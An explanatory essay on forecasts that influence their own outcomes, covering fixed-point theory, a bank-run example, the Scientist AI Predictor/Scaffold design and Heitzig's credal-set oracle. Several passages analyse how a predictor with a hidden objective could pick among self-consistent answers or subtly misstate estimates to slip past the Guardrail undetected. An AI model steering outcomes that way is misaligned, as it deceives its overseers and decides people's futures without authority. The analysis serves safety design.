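# Forecasts that influence their own outcome: several self-consistent answers and the room they leave for a hidden objective

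## How a forecast can have several answers that would each come true

Some forecasts change the thing they forecast. When a central bank says it expects a recession, firms may put off investment, which makes a recession more likely. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether public forecasts of social events can be correct, and the argument has returned in research on AI systems whose only task is to predict. Much of it has concerned forecasts that turn out false because they were published. But there can also be several different forecasts that would each come true if published, and then something has to determine which one is published.

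### A bank run with three right answers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the number before they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces the probability p, the probability of a run becomes

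f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A *performative query* is a question whose announced answer changes the probability of the event. Its *reaction function* f maps each forecast p that the newspaper could announce to the probability the event then has. A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point* of f, when f(p) = p, meaning it is still right once people have read it.

At p = 0.1, the factor (p − 0.1) is zero, so the whole product is zero and the run has probability 0.1, as announced. The same happens at 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper can therefore truthfully report that a run is unlikely, somewhat more likely than not, or close to certain.

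| Announced p | Resulting f(p) | f(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| **0.1** | **0.100** | **0** |
| 0.2 | 0.158 | −0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.355 | −0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| **0.6** | **0.600** | **0** |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | +0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | +0.021 |
| **0.9** | **0.900** | **0** |
| 1.0 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

On a graph, the diagonal is the line where forecast and outcome agree. The curve of f starts above the diagonal, crosses below it at 0.1, above it at 0.6 and below it again at 0.9. It stays close to the diagonal throughout. Between 0.1 and 0.9 no announcement misses by more than 0.054, so a reader who tolerates an error of six percentage points would have to accept any number in that range. The three factors in f determine where the crossings fall, and nobody estimated the curve from real depositors.

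The fixed points differ in whether repeated revision shrinks or enlarges a small error. Suppose the newspaper announces a number, works out how likely a run is given that announcement, announces the new figure instead, and keeps repeating this. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the error by roughly the slope of f at that point. The slope is 1 − 1.5(3p² − 3.2p + 0.69), which is 0.4 at p = 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. An error of 0.01 around 0.1 shrinks to 0.004 in one round, while the same error around 0.6 grows to about 0.012 and keeps growing. A newspaper that starts at 0.55 will announce 0.538, then 0.523, then 0.505, and reach about 0.10 after fifteen rounds. One that starts at 0.65 climbs towards 0.9. The fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 are called *stable* because small errors around them shrink, and 0.6 is called *unstable* because they grow.

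Re-forecasting only moves the choice between answers to the choice of a starting number. Every start below 0.6 leads to 0.1, every start above it leads to 0.9, and only a start at exactly 0.6 stays there. Although 0.6 is unstable, it can still be a correct forecast. If the newspaper announces exactly 0.6, once, and depositors react as f describes, the run has probability 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues mostly take f(p) to be the forecaster's own belief about the event, given that it has announced p. One can also take f(p) to be the event's actual probability given that announcement. The two readings agree only if the forecaster understands its audience. If it misunderstands them, it can publish a forecast that is self-consistent according to its own beliefs but still wrong.

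### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In the bank-run example, announcing a higher probability makes a run more likely (except for an imperceptible dip very close to zero). Such forecasts are self-fulfilling, and their reaction functions slope upward. A forecast is self-defeating if raising it makes the event less likely, in which case the function slopes downward. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of each from digital platforms. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it.

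The difference comes from how people respond to what they expect of each other. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models this with "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. Terms vary across this literature. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, already complained that writers applied "reflexive prediction" to quite distinct phenomena. Oesterheld and colleagues call every fixed point self-fulfilling, whichever way the curve slopes. Below, we use "self-fulfilling" in the sense that depends on the slope.

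The slope of the curve limits how many self-consistent answers there can be. A curve that only falls can cross the rising diagonal at most once, so a purely self-defeating question has either one self-consistent answer or none.

### When a self-consistent forecast exists, and when there is only one

If f is continuous, at least one forecast comes true, meaning that f(p) = p. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. Because f has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some p in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a traffic forecast has f(p) = 1 − p. If the radio announces a jam with probability 0.3, the jam has probability 0.7, and announcing 0.7 makes it 0.3, but an announcement of 0.5 comes true. Repeated re-forecasting from 0.3 would never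 reach 0.5, because it would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7.

There is only one self-consistent forecast if the public reacts weakly enough. Suppose that any change in the forecast changes the resulting probability by at most a fixed fraction of that amount, and that this fraction is below 1. Then, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one forecast is self-consistent, and repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it produces converges to it from any starting point. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.4, and starting at 0.8 gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on towards 0.4.

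For a single probability, if a smooth f has two fixed points, it rises between them by exactly as much as p does, so its average slope there is 1. Several self-consistent answers therefore require a range of forecasts over which people react strongly enough that each additional percentage point announced raises the risk by at least one percentage point. In the bank-run function, the slope exceeds 1 from p = 0.3 to about p = 0.77. The condition is demanding, and whether actual bank runs or elections meet it is an empirical question.

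A function that jumps may lack a fixed point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses a function that equals p + 0.01 for every p up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 for every p above it. Whatever probability the forecaster announces, the true one differs by one percentage point. A function can lack a fixed point only if it jumps downward. If f never falls, a theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees a fixed point even when f jumps upward.

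Downward jumps arise in practice because many institutions act on thresholds. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give pupils extra attention depending on whether their predicted probabilities fall above or below a cut-off. Suppose a pupil whose announced risk of dropping out is 0.5 or more gets help that brings the risk down to 0.2, while a pupil with a lower announced risk gets no help and has a true risk of 0.7. Then no single number is right, because any announcement below 0.5 is too low and any announcement of 0.5 or above is too high.

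### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought in 1928 that such effects ruled out economic forecasting. By Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, he held that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so necessarily invalidated the forecast. He thought this problem affected predictions about the social world in general, but not predictions about nature.

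Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. They modeled a market in which the price depends on suppliers' expectations, which in turn depend on the published forecast. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can produce a bandwagon effect (voters join the predicted winner) or an underdog effect (they rally to the loser). Both papers used Brouwer's theorem to show that if the reaction function is continuous and bounded, at least one public forecast comes true. Simon illustrated this with a square whose diagonal marks the points where forecast and outcome are equal. Any unbroken line drawn inside the square from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal.

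The 1954 result answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but it is less help to a working forecaster. Palacio-Vera points out that finding the correct forecast requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief gives a different fixed point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the view of critics that continuous reaction functions describe social life so badly that the 1954 result rarely applies. It also connects the 1954 papers with the "sunspot" models of the 1980s, in which an economy has several equilibria and a signal with no economic content can determine which one occurs.

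The 1954 proofs show that at least one self-consistent forecast exists. They do not establish how many there are, and one was enough to refute the claim that such a forecast is impossible.

Machine learning came to the subject late and called it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something instead of describing something. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues applied the word to predictive models in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their main example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually notice only that the data have shifted, so they retrain the model, and the new model shifts the data again.

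Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties one might want in a model that influences what it predicts. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that would result from its own use. For forecasts of a single probability, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. The word "stable" can mislead, because all three answers in the bank-run example are performatively stable, including 0.6, even though re-forecasting moves away from it.

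A self-consistent forecast can differ from the one that scores best, as the example of a biased coin shows. The coin's chance of heads depends partly on a known feature and partly on the forecast itself. If each influence has a strength of 0.2 and the feature favours heads, the self-consistent forecast is 0.75. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.83, but announcing it gives heads a probability of only about 0.77. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Here the report does affect it, and the *score-maximising forecast* overstates the chance of heads because doing so makes the coin easier to predict.

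The paper's main theorem is that retraining converges to a single performatively stable model if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. For one probability under squared error, retraining means announcing f of the previous forecast, and the requirement on the data becomes Banach's condition. The bank-run function violates this condition, which allows retraining to end at two different forecasts.

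Until recently, work on finding performatively stable models relied on some assumption of continuity. Perdomo's 2025 paper drops this assumption for cases where the forecast affects the outcome but not the facts it is based on. It proves that a forecaster who can publish forecasts and watch what happens can always efficiently find a *calibrated* forecasting rule, meaning that when the rule forecasts 30 per cent, the event happens about 30 per cent of the time. The guarantee extends to any suitable list of further statistical tests, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The method is to run a known algorithm that stays calibrated even against an adversary, keep every rule it produces, and pick one of them at random for each new forecast.

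Choosing the forecast at random gets around the jump. With the earlier function, which always puts the truth one percentage point away from the forecast, a forecaster can announce 0.5 half the time and a number slightly above 0.5 the other half. One of these forecasts is a point too low and the other a point too high, so the errors cancel on average, and no test that varies continuously with the forecast can separate the two numbers.

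Perdomo presents this result cautiously. The randomised forecaster in the example has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could produce there, whereas always announcing 0 or always announcing 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. The proof also doesn't determine which calibrated rule the forecaster will end up using. In the bank-run example, a newspaper is calibrated if it always announces 0.1, always announces 0.9, or tosses a coin to choose between them. This is because runs follow a tenth of the 0.1 announcements and nine tenths of the 0.9 announcements.

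### What picks one

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, whereas a *coherence test* checks only whether a forecaster's answers to related questions obey the laws of probability together. The simplest is the negation check, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to a run and 0.6 to no run, a trader can sell it a ticket on each at 60 cents, pay out one dollar whatever happens, and keep 20 cents. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures violations by the profit such a trader could make. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies a broader version of the idea to stock market forecasts and finds that incoherence is common and often sizable. These tests catch real faults in today's models, but in the bank-run example a forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 0.1 and 0.9 for run and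 no run, 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.9 and 0.1.

This has become pressing because of a proposal for safer AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argued for building a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, instead of AI agents that act in the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work the design out formally. A trained network, the *Predictor*, estimates probabilities, and separate code, the *Scaffold*, decides which answer to release, if any. The Predictor has to handle *interventional queries*, in which it estimates how likely the event is if the announced answer is set to some value q, written do(answer = q). Repeating the query for every q traces out the Predictor's estimate of the reaction function. The paper's condition for releasing an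 answer q is that the Predictor still gives q under do(answer = q). This is self-consistency again, and the paper notes that several answers may satisfy it, or none.

The designers want to keep out a *hidden objective*, a preference about outcomes that shapes a system's answers although nobody specified it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) calls this "implicit agency" and traces it to training that imitates people or rewards answers for their effects. Ordinarily, such a preference would have to make answers less accurate, and an auditor could hope to catch the errors. When several answers are self-consistent, the preference need not cause any errors. A system with some leaning towards the bank's failure could announce 0.9 and be right. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would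 each come true if investors read them. Whichever number the system gives, it decides something about her future on grounds that her question didn't supply. Heitzig argues from what a capable system could do and does not report observing one do so.

A *selection rule* is whatever turns several self-consistent answers into one published number. It may be a line of code that somebody wrote and checked, the number from which a re-forecasting loop happens to start, or a by-product of training that nobody has looked at. It is not part of the reaction function. For the depositors, it determines whether the chance of a run is 10 per cent or 90 per cent, and the newspaper's forecast will be accurate in either case.

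## The view that an explicit, audited rule should choose

Bengio and colleagues accept that a question may have several self-consistent answers, and they do not try to reduce the number. They want separate code, rather than the network that estimates probabilities, to choose among them using criteria that people have written in advance and can inspect. A hidden objective inside the network then could not directly decide which answer is given.

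### How the choice ends up in the Scaffold

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, where the output might be 0.05. Engineers train the Predictor on a fixed set of records. They enter most text as a report that somebody said something, and enter only measurements, executed computations and proofs as facts. The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities one gets by starting from a broad prior over causal models of the world and updating on exactly those records.

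A published forecast is an event, so the model needs a variable for it. Bengio and colleagues treat this variable as set from outside. If a well-informed newspaper announces 0.9, a reader may infer that the bank was already in trouble. Under do(answer = 0.9), however, somebody sets the announcement to 0.9 regardless of the bank's condition, so it is no evidence about the past and only its effect on depositors matters. To teach the Predictor this difference, the designers suggest including statements in do-notation in the training data, and deliberately setting up small situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and recording what happens.

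The consequences of releasing an answer must not influence any part of the training run that produced the Predictor, including the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. If depositors queue outside the bank after the newspaper prints 0.9, that fact can be used only in a later, larger dataset for training a successor. Without this restriction, training could favour networks that make the world easier to predict, because a self-consistent answer of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for a self-consistent answer of 0.6.

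Under these two conditions the training target is unique. For every announcement q there is exactly one posterior probability of a run, so the Predictor has to learn a single curve, namely the reaction function f as far as the data reveal it. It does not matter to the Predictor that this curve crosses the diagonal three times. Several answers compete only when the Scaffold has to release one number. In their Definition 3.41, Bengio and colleagues ask it to find a q with

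q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

They argue that such answers fit the Predictor's model of the world best and are therefore more accurate. The search is easy for a single probability because the Scaffold releases answers with a fixed number of binary digits. With eight digits, there are 255 possible announcements between 0 and 1, and the Scaffold can query the Predictor about each.

If the Scaffold searched by repeated re-forecasting instead, its starting number would determine which self-consistent answer it reached before any criterion was applied, so that number would need auditing too.

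### What the rule may take into account

Requirement 5.19 of the same paper requires every selection step outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. These steps include deciding whether to release an answer and breaking ties between self-consistent answers. Acceptable criteria include the training objective, calibration on the fixed dataset, results on fixed test suites, and the *residual*, the gap between an announcement and the probability it would produce. The Scaffold may also use the Predictor's estimates of harm, for instance by preferring the candidate with the lower predicted probability of a harmful event. Bengio and colleagues do not rank these criteria. They describe the requirement as sufficient for their analysis and leave open what other kinds of Scaffold would need.

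A few months earlier, in LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) had instead proposed training the estimator only on questions about what would happen if it were to output q, for different values of q. In a footnote, they suggest that if several predictions would be consistent with the world, one can choose among them without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits least about the future.

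All five people who wrote the overview also signed the later paper, so this is hardly a dispute between camps. But a rule that prefers the less harmful answer depends on the consequences of each answer, while the footnote recommends a rule that does not take consequences into account.

### The criteria applied to the bank run

Suppose the harmful event is the run itself, and the baseline, the probability of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, is 0.3. The original example gives no baseline, so this number is invented for illustration. The three self-consistent answers then compare as follows under the criteria.

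| Criterion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Newspaper announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective, calibration on past data | same | same | same | undecided |
| Smallest residual, exact arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| Smallest residual, eight binary digits | 0.00093 | 0.00035 | 0.00056 | 0.6 |
| Lowest predicted probability of harm | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Highest entropy, in bits | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
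| Smallest distance from baseline, in probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Smallest distance from baseline, in log-odds | 1.35 | 1.25 | 3.04 | 0.6 |

The training objective and calibration measure a Predictor as a whole, so they can help to choose between two Predictors but not among these three answers, which all come from the same one.

In exact arithmetic, residuals cannot separate the self-consistent answers, because each has a residual of zero by definition. In practice, the Scaffold rounds. None of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 is a finite binary fraction, and with eight binary digits the nearest available announcements all miss by the same 0.0016. The residual is roughly this rounding error times the difference between the slope of f and 1. That difference is 0.6 at the lowest answer, 0.225 at the middle one and 0.36 at the highest. A line of code that takes the smallest residual would therefore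 announce 0.6, only because the curve crosses the diagonal at a shallow angle there. An auditor could read and approve the line without foreseeing this. The obvious repair is to treat all residuals below some tolerance as ties, which leaves the choice to another criterion.

The residual also serves as the fallback when no self-consistent answer exists, and using it then can cause harm. Take the pupil from the previous section, whose risk of dropping out is 0.7 without help and 0.2 with it, and who gets help if the announced risk is at least 0.5. Announcing just under 0.5 is off by about 0.2, while announcing 0.5 is off by 0.3. Minimizing the residual therefore leaves the pupil without help. In Perdomo's example, every announcement is off by exactly one percentage point, so the residual gives no basis for choosing among them.

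Fornasiere and colleagues do not define "commit least" in their footnote. A natural reading is to choose the answer with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is greatest at a probability of 0.5. The newspaper would then announce 0.6, the unstable answer, and would drift away from it if it recalculated its figure every day. Consequences play no part in the rule, but announcing 0.6 makes a run six times as likely as announcing 0.1 would.

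Committing least could also mean staying as close as possible to the baseline, which is what would have happened anyway. If the baseline is 0.3, the nearest self-consistent answer is 0.1 when distance is measured in probability, but 0.6 when it is measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which Bengio and colleagues measure harm. The idea of committing least gives no reason to prefer either scale. Heitzig raises a related objection to choosing the stable answer nearest the baseline. Such a rule switches at the midpoint between two stable answers, which has no significance for how people behave. In the bank-run example the midpoint is 0.5, so from a baseline of 0.55 the rule would choose 0.9, although re-forecasting from 0.55 leads down to 0.1.

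Two criteria in the table pick 0.1, the answer that makes a run least likely. Distance in probability picks it only because the assumed baseline is low enough; with a baseline of 0.4, it would pick 0.6. Predicted harm picks 0.1 whatever the baseline, because it depends on what happens to the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues had already written that oracles that take their influence into account should choose good fixed points over bad ones, if good ones exist. They also mention a more cautious policy, which is to use such a system only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. A Scaffold could follow this policy by declining to answer whenever it finds more than one. But the probability of a run would then stay at the baseline, which in this example is three times what it would be after an announcement of 0.1.

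### Steering openly

Someone who chooses the least harmful self-consistent answer is choosing what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues write that their requirement makes any agency at the moment of release explicit and audited, when it might otherwise be implicit in the Predictor. Either a hidden preference for the bank failing or a written preference for it surviving could decide between the self-consistent answers, but people can read the written preference, object to it and change it.

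How much this helps depends on how harm is defined. Suppose the bank is insolvent and delay will make its eventual collapse more expensive. If the designers define harm as a run this month, the newspaper announces 0.1. If they define it as depositors losing their savings within five years, the best announcement may be 0.9. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to the designers, calling it a very difficult normative question. They add that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs need not be perfect because it affects only the Guardrail and the safety analysis. That argument is weaker if the definition also breaks ties, because it then influences which of the possible outcomes people get. Still, choosing among three candidates puts far less pressure on a flawed definition than searching freely over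 actions would.

The Guardrail is a check the Scaffold makes before releasing an answer. It compares the Predictor's estimate of harm if the answer goes out with its estimate if nothing goes out, and it withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by a threshold α or more. From a baseline of 0.3, announcing 0.6 raises the log-odds of a run by 1.25 and announcing 0.9 raises them by 3.04, so a threshold of 1 blocks both. Announcing 0.1 lowers them, so it passes. The order of the steps matters, because a Scaffold that first chose 0.6 for its entropy and then applied the Guardrail would print nothing, even though 0.1 would have passed and come true.

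The harm criterion, the Guardrail and the list of candidates all depend on the Predictor's numbers, and a network with a leaning towards the bank's failure could exploit that. Suppose it overstates the risk of a run for announcements between 0.1 and 0.6. The true curve lies at most 0.054 below the diagonal there, so an error of no more than 0.055 is enough to lift the estimated curve above it. The candidates 0.1 and 0.6 then disappear, and the Scaffold finds only 0.9. If the newspaper prints 0.9, the forecast comes true. Nobody sees the error, because the newspaper never announces, for example, 0.3 and so never learns what would have followed. An error in the other direction, of at most 0.023 between 0.6 and 0.9, would leave only 0.1.

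This is the proposal's weakest point, and researchers on both sides acknowledge the difficulty. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such hypothetical announcements an open problem. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities, which also relies on the estimated reaction function, and points out that we can observe an outcome only for the report actually made. Bengio and colleagues rely on the Predictor to generalise from causal mechanisms it has learned elsewhere, and they require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm.

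Even so, separating the choice from the network helps. If the network picked the announcement, it could favour 0.9 without making any error. When the Scaffold chooses, the network can favour 0.9 only by misstating the reaction function by several percentage points over a range of announcements, which training penalises. With a baseline of 0.3, it would also have to give the Guardrail false information, because the Guardrail would otherwise block 0.9.

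An audited rule may also change the reactions it depends on. If depositors learn that the newspaper always prints the most reassuring self-consistent figure, some may stop believing a forecast of 0.1, and then 0.1 may no longer be self-consistent. The formal definition can account for this, because public knowledge of the rule is part of the context x. But an auditor who tests the rule on behavior from before people knew about it will be using the old reaction curve instead of the one that applies once the rule is public.

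### What the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues answer the worry about misleading estimates with a probabilistic argument. They say that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, but that such Predictors are rare and nothing in training rewards them.

Their Theorem 5.26 puts this into a formula. Choose a harmful event and a tolerated increase in its log-odds. A Predictor is *dangerous* if releasing its answers behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of the event by more than that, compared with never answering, where the true posterior supplies the probabilities. Then group all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R_shell be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are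 still random. Let C_bad be a bound on the factor by which training increases this fraction within any band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If one random network in a trillion is dangerous in the worst band and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. The proof is just a sum over the bands, so the result depends on the assumptions that training does not concentrate on dangerous Predictors much more than chance would, and that it does not reach any set of Predictors that had probability zero at the start.

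Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because severe harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could do such harm only if the Guardrail misjudged 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. They stress that the number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. For C_bad, they argue that training carries no signal about the consequences of releasing answers (a property they call consequence-invariance), so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

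Neither quantity can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result in the paper's appendix. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is safe in the limit if the posterior behind the Guardrail is safe.

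The bank run fits this argument badly, because a single announcement decides whether it happens. By the same rough arithmetic, one Predictor in a hundred could cause a harm that needs only one misjudgement. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that take many errors or very large ones, so the bank run falls outside the theorem's scope and does not refute it. The theorem would cover a Predictor that tilted its answers to thousands of such questions in the same direction.

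The Scaffold they describe also differs from the one the theorem covers. When they introduce harmful events, they let q be an approximate solution of the self-consistency equation. In the next definition, 5.11, which specifies the system the theorem applies to, q is Q(y | x), the Predictor's estimate with no announcement set. LawZero's plain account matches the later definition. The Scaffold requests the probability, compares the harm from releasing it with the harm from releasing nothing, and then answers or abstains, without searching for a self-consistent answer.

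When the answer affects the event, the estimate Q(y | x) has to average over possible announcements, weighted by the probability the Predictor assigns to each. If it assigns equal probability to every announcement from 0 to 1, its estimate of a run is about 0.489. Publishing 0.489 gives a run a probability of about 0.462, so the forecast is not self-consistent. If the Predictor instead assigns probability 1 to an announcement of 0.9, its estimate is 0.9, and publishing that gives a run a probability of 0.9. The probabilities it assigns to announcements then act as the selection rule. They come from the prior and the data and are internal to the network, and no audited criterion applies to them. Bengio and colleagues come close to this point in a random-walk example, where they assume a uniform prior over released predictions and note that their conclusion depends on it.

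One can repair the definition by letting q be the self-consistent answer that the audited rule selects. The proof still holds, because the only fact it uses about dangerous Predictors is how common they are. But the argument that they are rare may fail. With a bad enough rule, the true posterior itself would count as dangerous, and so would most Predictors close to it. R_shell would then be near 1, making the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by separately assuming that the posterior behind the Guardrail adds no more than the tolerated risk over the whole course of deployment. They say that designers must check or assume this for each harmful event and each way of deploying the system, since many releases that are acceptable individually could add up to a large effect. The safety of the selection rule therefore depends on this assumption, which the theorem does not independently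 support.

The theorem also measures harm only against what would happen if no forecast were published. Suppose the bank is already shaky and a run has probability 0.85 if the newspaper prints nothing. Announcing 0.9 raises the log-odds by only 0.46, so a Guardrail with a threshold of 1 allows it. Announcing 0.1 would have been just as accurate and would have cut the risk to 10 per cent. If a Predictor steered the newspaper towards 0.9, the measured harm would be a rise of five percentage points, which leaves out the reduction of seventy-five points that announcing 0.1 would have brought.

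## The view that the system should report a set and choose nothing

Under an audited rule, people still decide which number the system reports, and Heitzig would rather nobody did. He accepts forecasts that influence their own outcomes, since people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore influenced, by its answers. He even criticizes counterfactual designs for having to set aside questions where the forecast affects the outcome. He worries instead about discretion over which self-consistent answer to give. His oracle therefore reports a *credal set*, a set of probabilities in place of a single number, and a mathematical rule fixed in advance determines which set. He proposes this rule for the step where Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria.

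Credal sets usually express a lack of evidence. A forecaster with poor data may believe only that the chance of rain lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study how to get such a forecaster to report that range honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a reading of the set as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that the evidence allows. Heitzig's sets can also be wide because the announcement itself helps to determine where in the range the truth falls. His oracle may therefore report a wide range even when it knows exactly how depositors would react to every possible announcement.

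### Which sets hold up once announced

The reaction function now has to accept sets, so f(C) is the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set C. This is still one number, because depositors who read "between 0.1 and 0.3" respond in a particular way. Announcing a set with one member, such as {0.9}, is the same as announcing 0.9. The empty set ∅ means giving no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

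The obvious requirement is that the true probability should lie in the announced set C, or f(C) ∈ C, but this is too weak to remove the choice. In the bank-run example, {0.1}, {0.6}, {0.9} and the whole range from 0 to 1 all satisfy it. Requiring the smallest such set doesn't help, because the three single-member sets are the same size and don't overlap.

Heitzig asks for more. A set C is *strongly self-consistent* if

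C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set C is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that would result from announcing any part of C, or nothing at all. The requirement covers a reader who fixes on the highest number in the answer, to the extent that this reader behaves as if the oracle had announced only that number. Every strongly self-consistent set also contains the baseline, since the empty set is a part of every set. So {0.9} no longer qualifies, unless 0.9 is also the probability of a run when the newspaper prints nothing.

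To show that such sets exist, Heitzig defines an operator on sets, F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}. The strongly self-consistent sets are exactly those that F leaves unchanged. F also preserves order. If C is contained in D, every subset of C is also a subset of D, so F(C) is contained in F(D). The simpler operation that turns C into {f(C)} does not preserve order, which is why F applies f to every subset of C.

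The Knaster–Tarski theorem relies only on the ordering of sets by inclusion, which F preserves, and its proof is short. Consider every set C for which F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that no part of C produces a probability outside it. The whole range from 0 to 1 is one such set. Let L be the intersection of all these sets. Since L lies inside each C, F(L) lies inside F(C) and hence inside C. This holds for every C, so F(L) ⊆ L. Applying F again gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is also one of these sets. L lies inside all of them, so L ⊆ F(L), and the two sets are equal. L is therefore strongly self-consistent, and it lies inside every other strongly self-consistent set. Heitzig's oracle reports this *least fixed point*.

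The proof does not require f to be continuous, so it still holds when f jumps at a threshold. If the forecast has no influence on the outcome, F maps every set to the same single number, and the oracle reports that number as an ordinary forecaster would.

### Computing the answer from silence

One can find the least set by starting from the empty answer and applying F repeatedly. Take the pupil whose risk of dropping out is 0.7 without help and 0.2 with it. Suppose counsellors who receive several numbers give help if the highest is at least 0.5.

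The only subset of the empty set is itself, and reporting it means staying silent. Silence leaves the risk at 0.7, so the first round gives {0.7}. In the second round, silence still gives 0.7, while announcing 0.7 brings help, which lowers the risk to 0.2. The set is now {0.2, 0.7}, which has four subsets. The empty set and {0.2} lead to 0.7, while {0.7} and {0.2, 0.7} lead to 0.2. This adds no new values, so the process stops. If the oracle reports "0.2 or 0.7", the counsellors help and the risk is 0.2, which is in the set, although no single number would have been right.

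In general the sets can grow very fast, because a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets. After five rounds they can have up to 65,536 members. The process may also go on forever, approaching a limit without reaching it. Heitzig therefore restricts the answers to closed sets, which contain their own limits, and shows that the rounds then lead to the least fixed point, provided that small changes in the announced set cause only small changes in the reaction.

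The problem is simpler if the answer has to be an interval. Heitzig's Theorem 13 assumes that the reaction to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the number rises. It also assumes the *no-overshoot condition*, which is that announcing a range never produces a probability outside the span of those that its individual members would produce. Under these assumptions, the answer runs from the baseline to the self-consistent number reached by repeatedly re-forecasting from the baseline.

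In the bank-run example, re-forecasting from the baseline of 0.3 leads down to 0.1, so the newspaper prints "between 0.1 and 0.3". Re-forecasting now has a fixed starting point, and the answer is the whole path from there.

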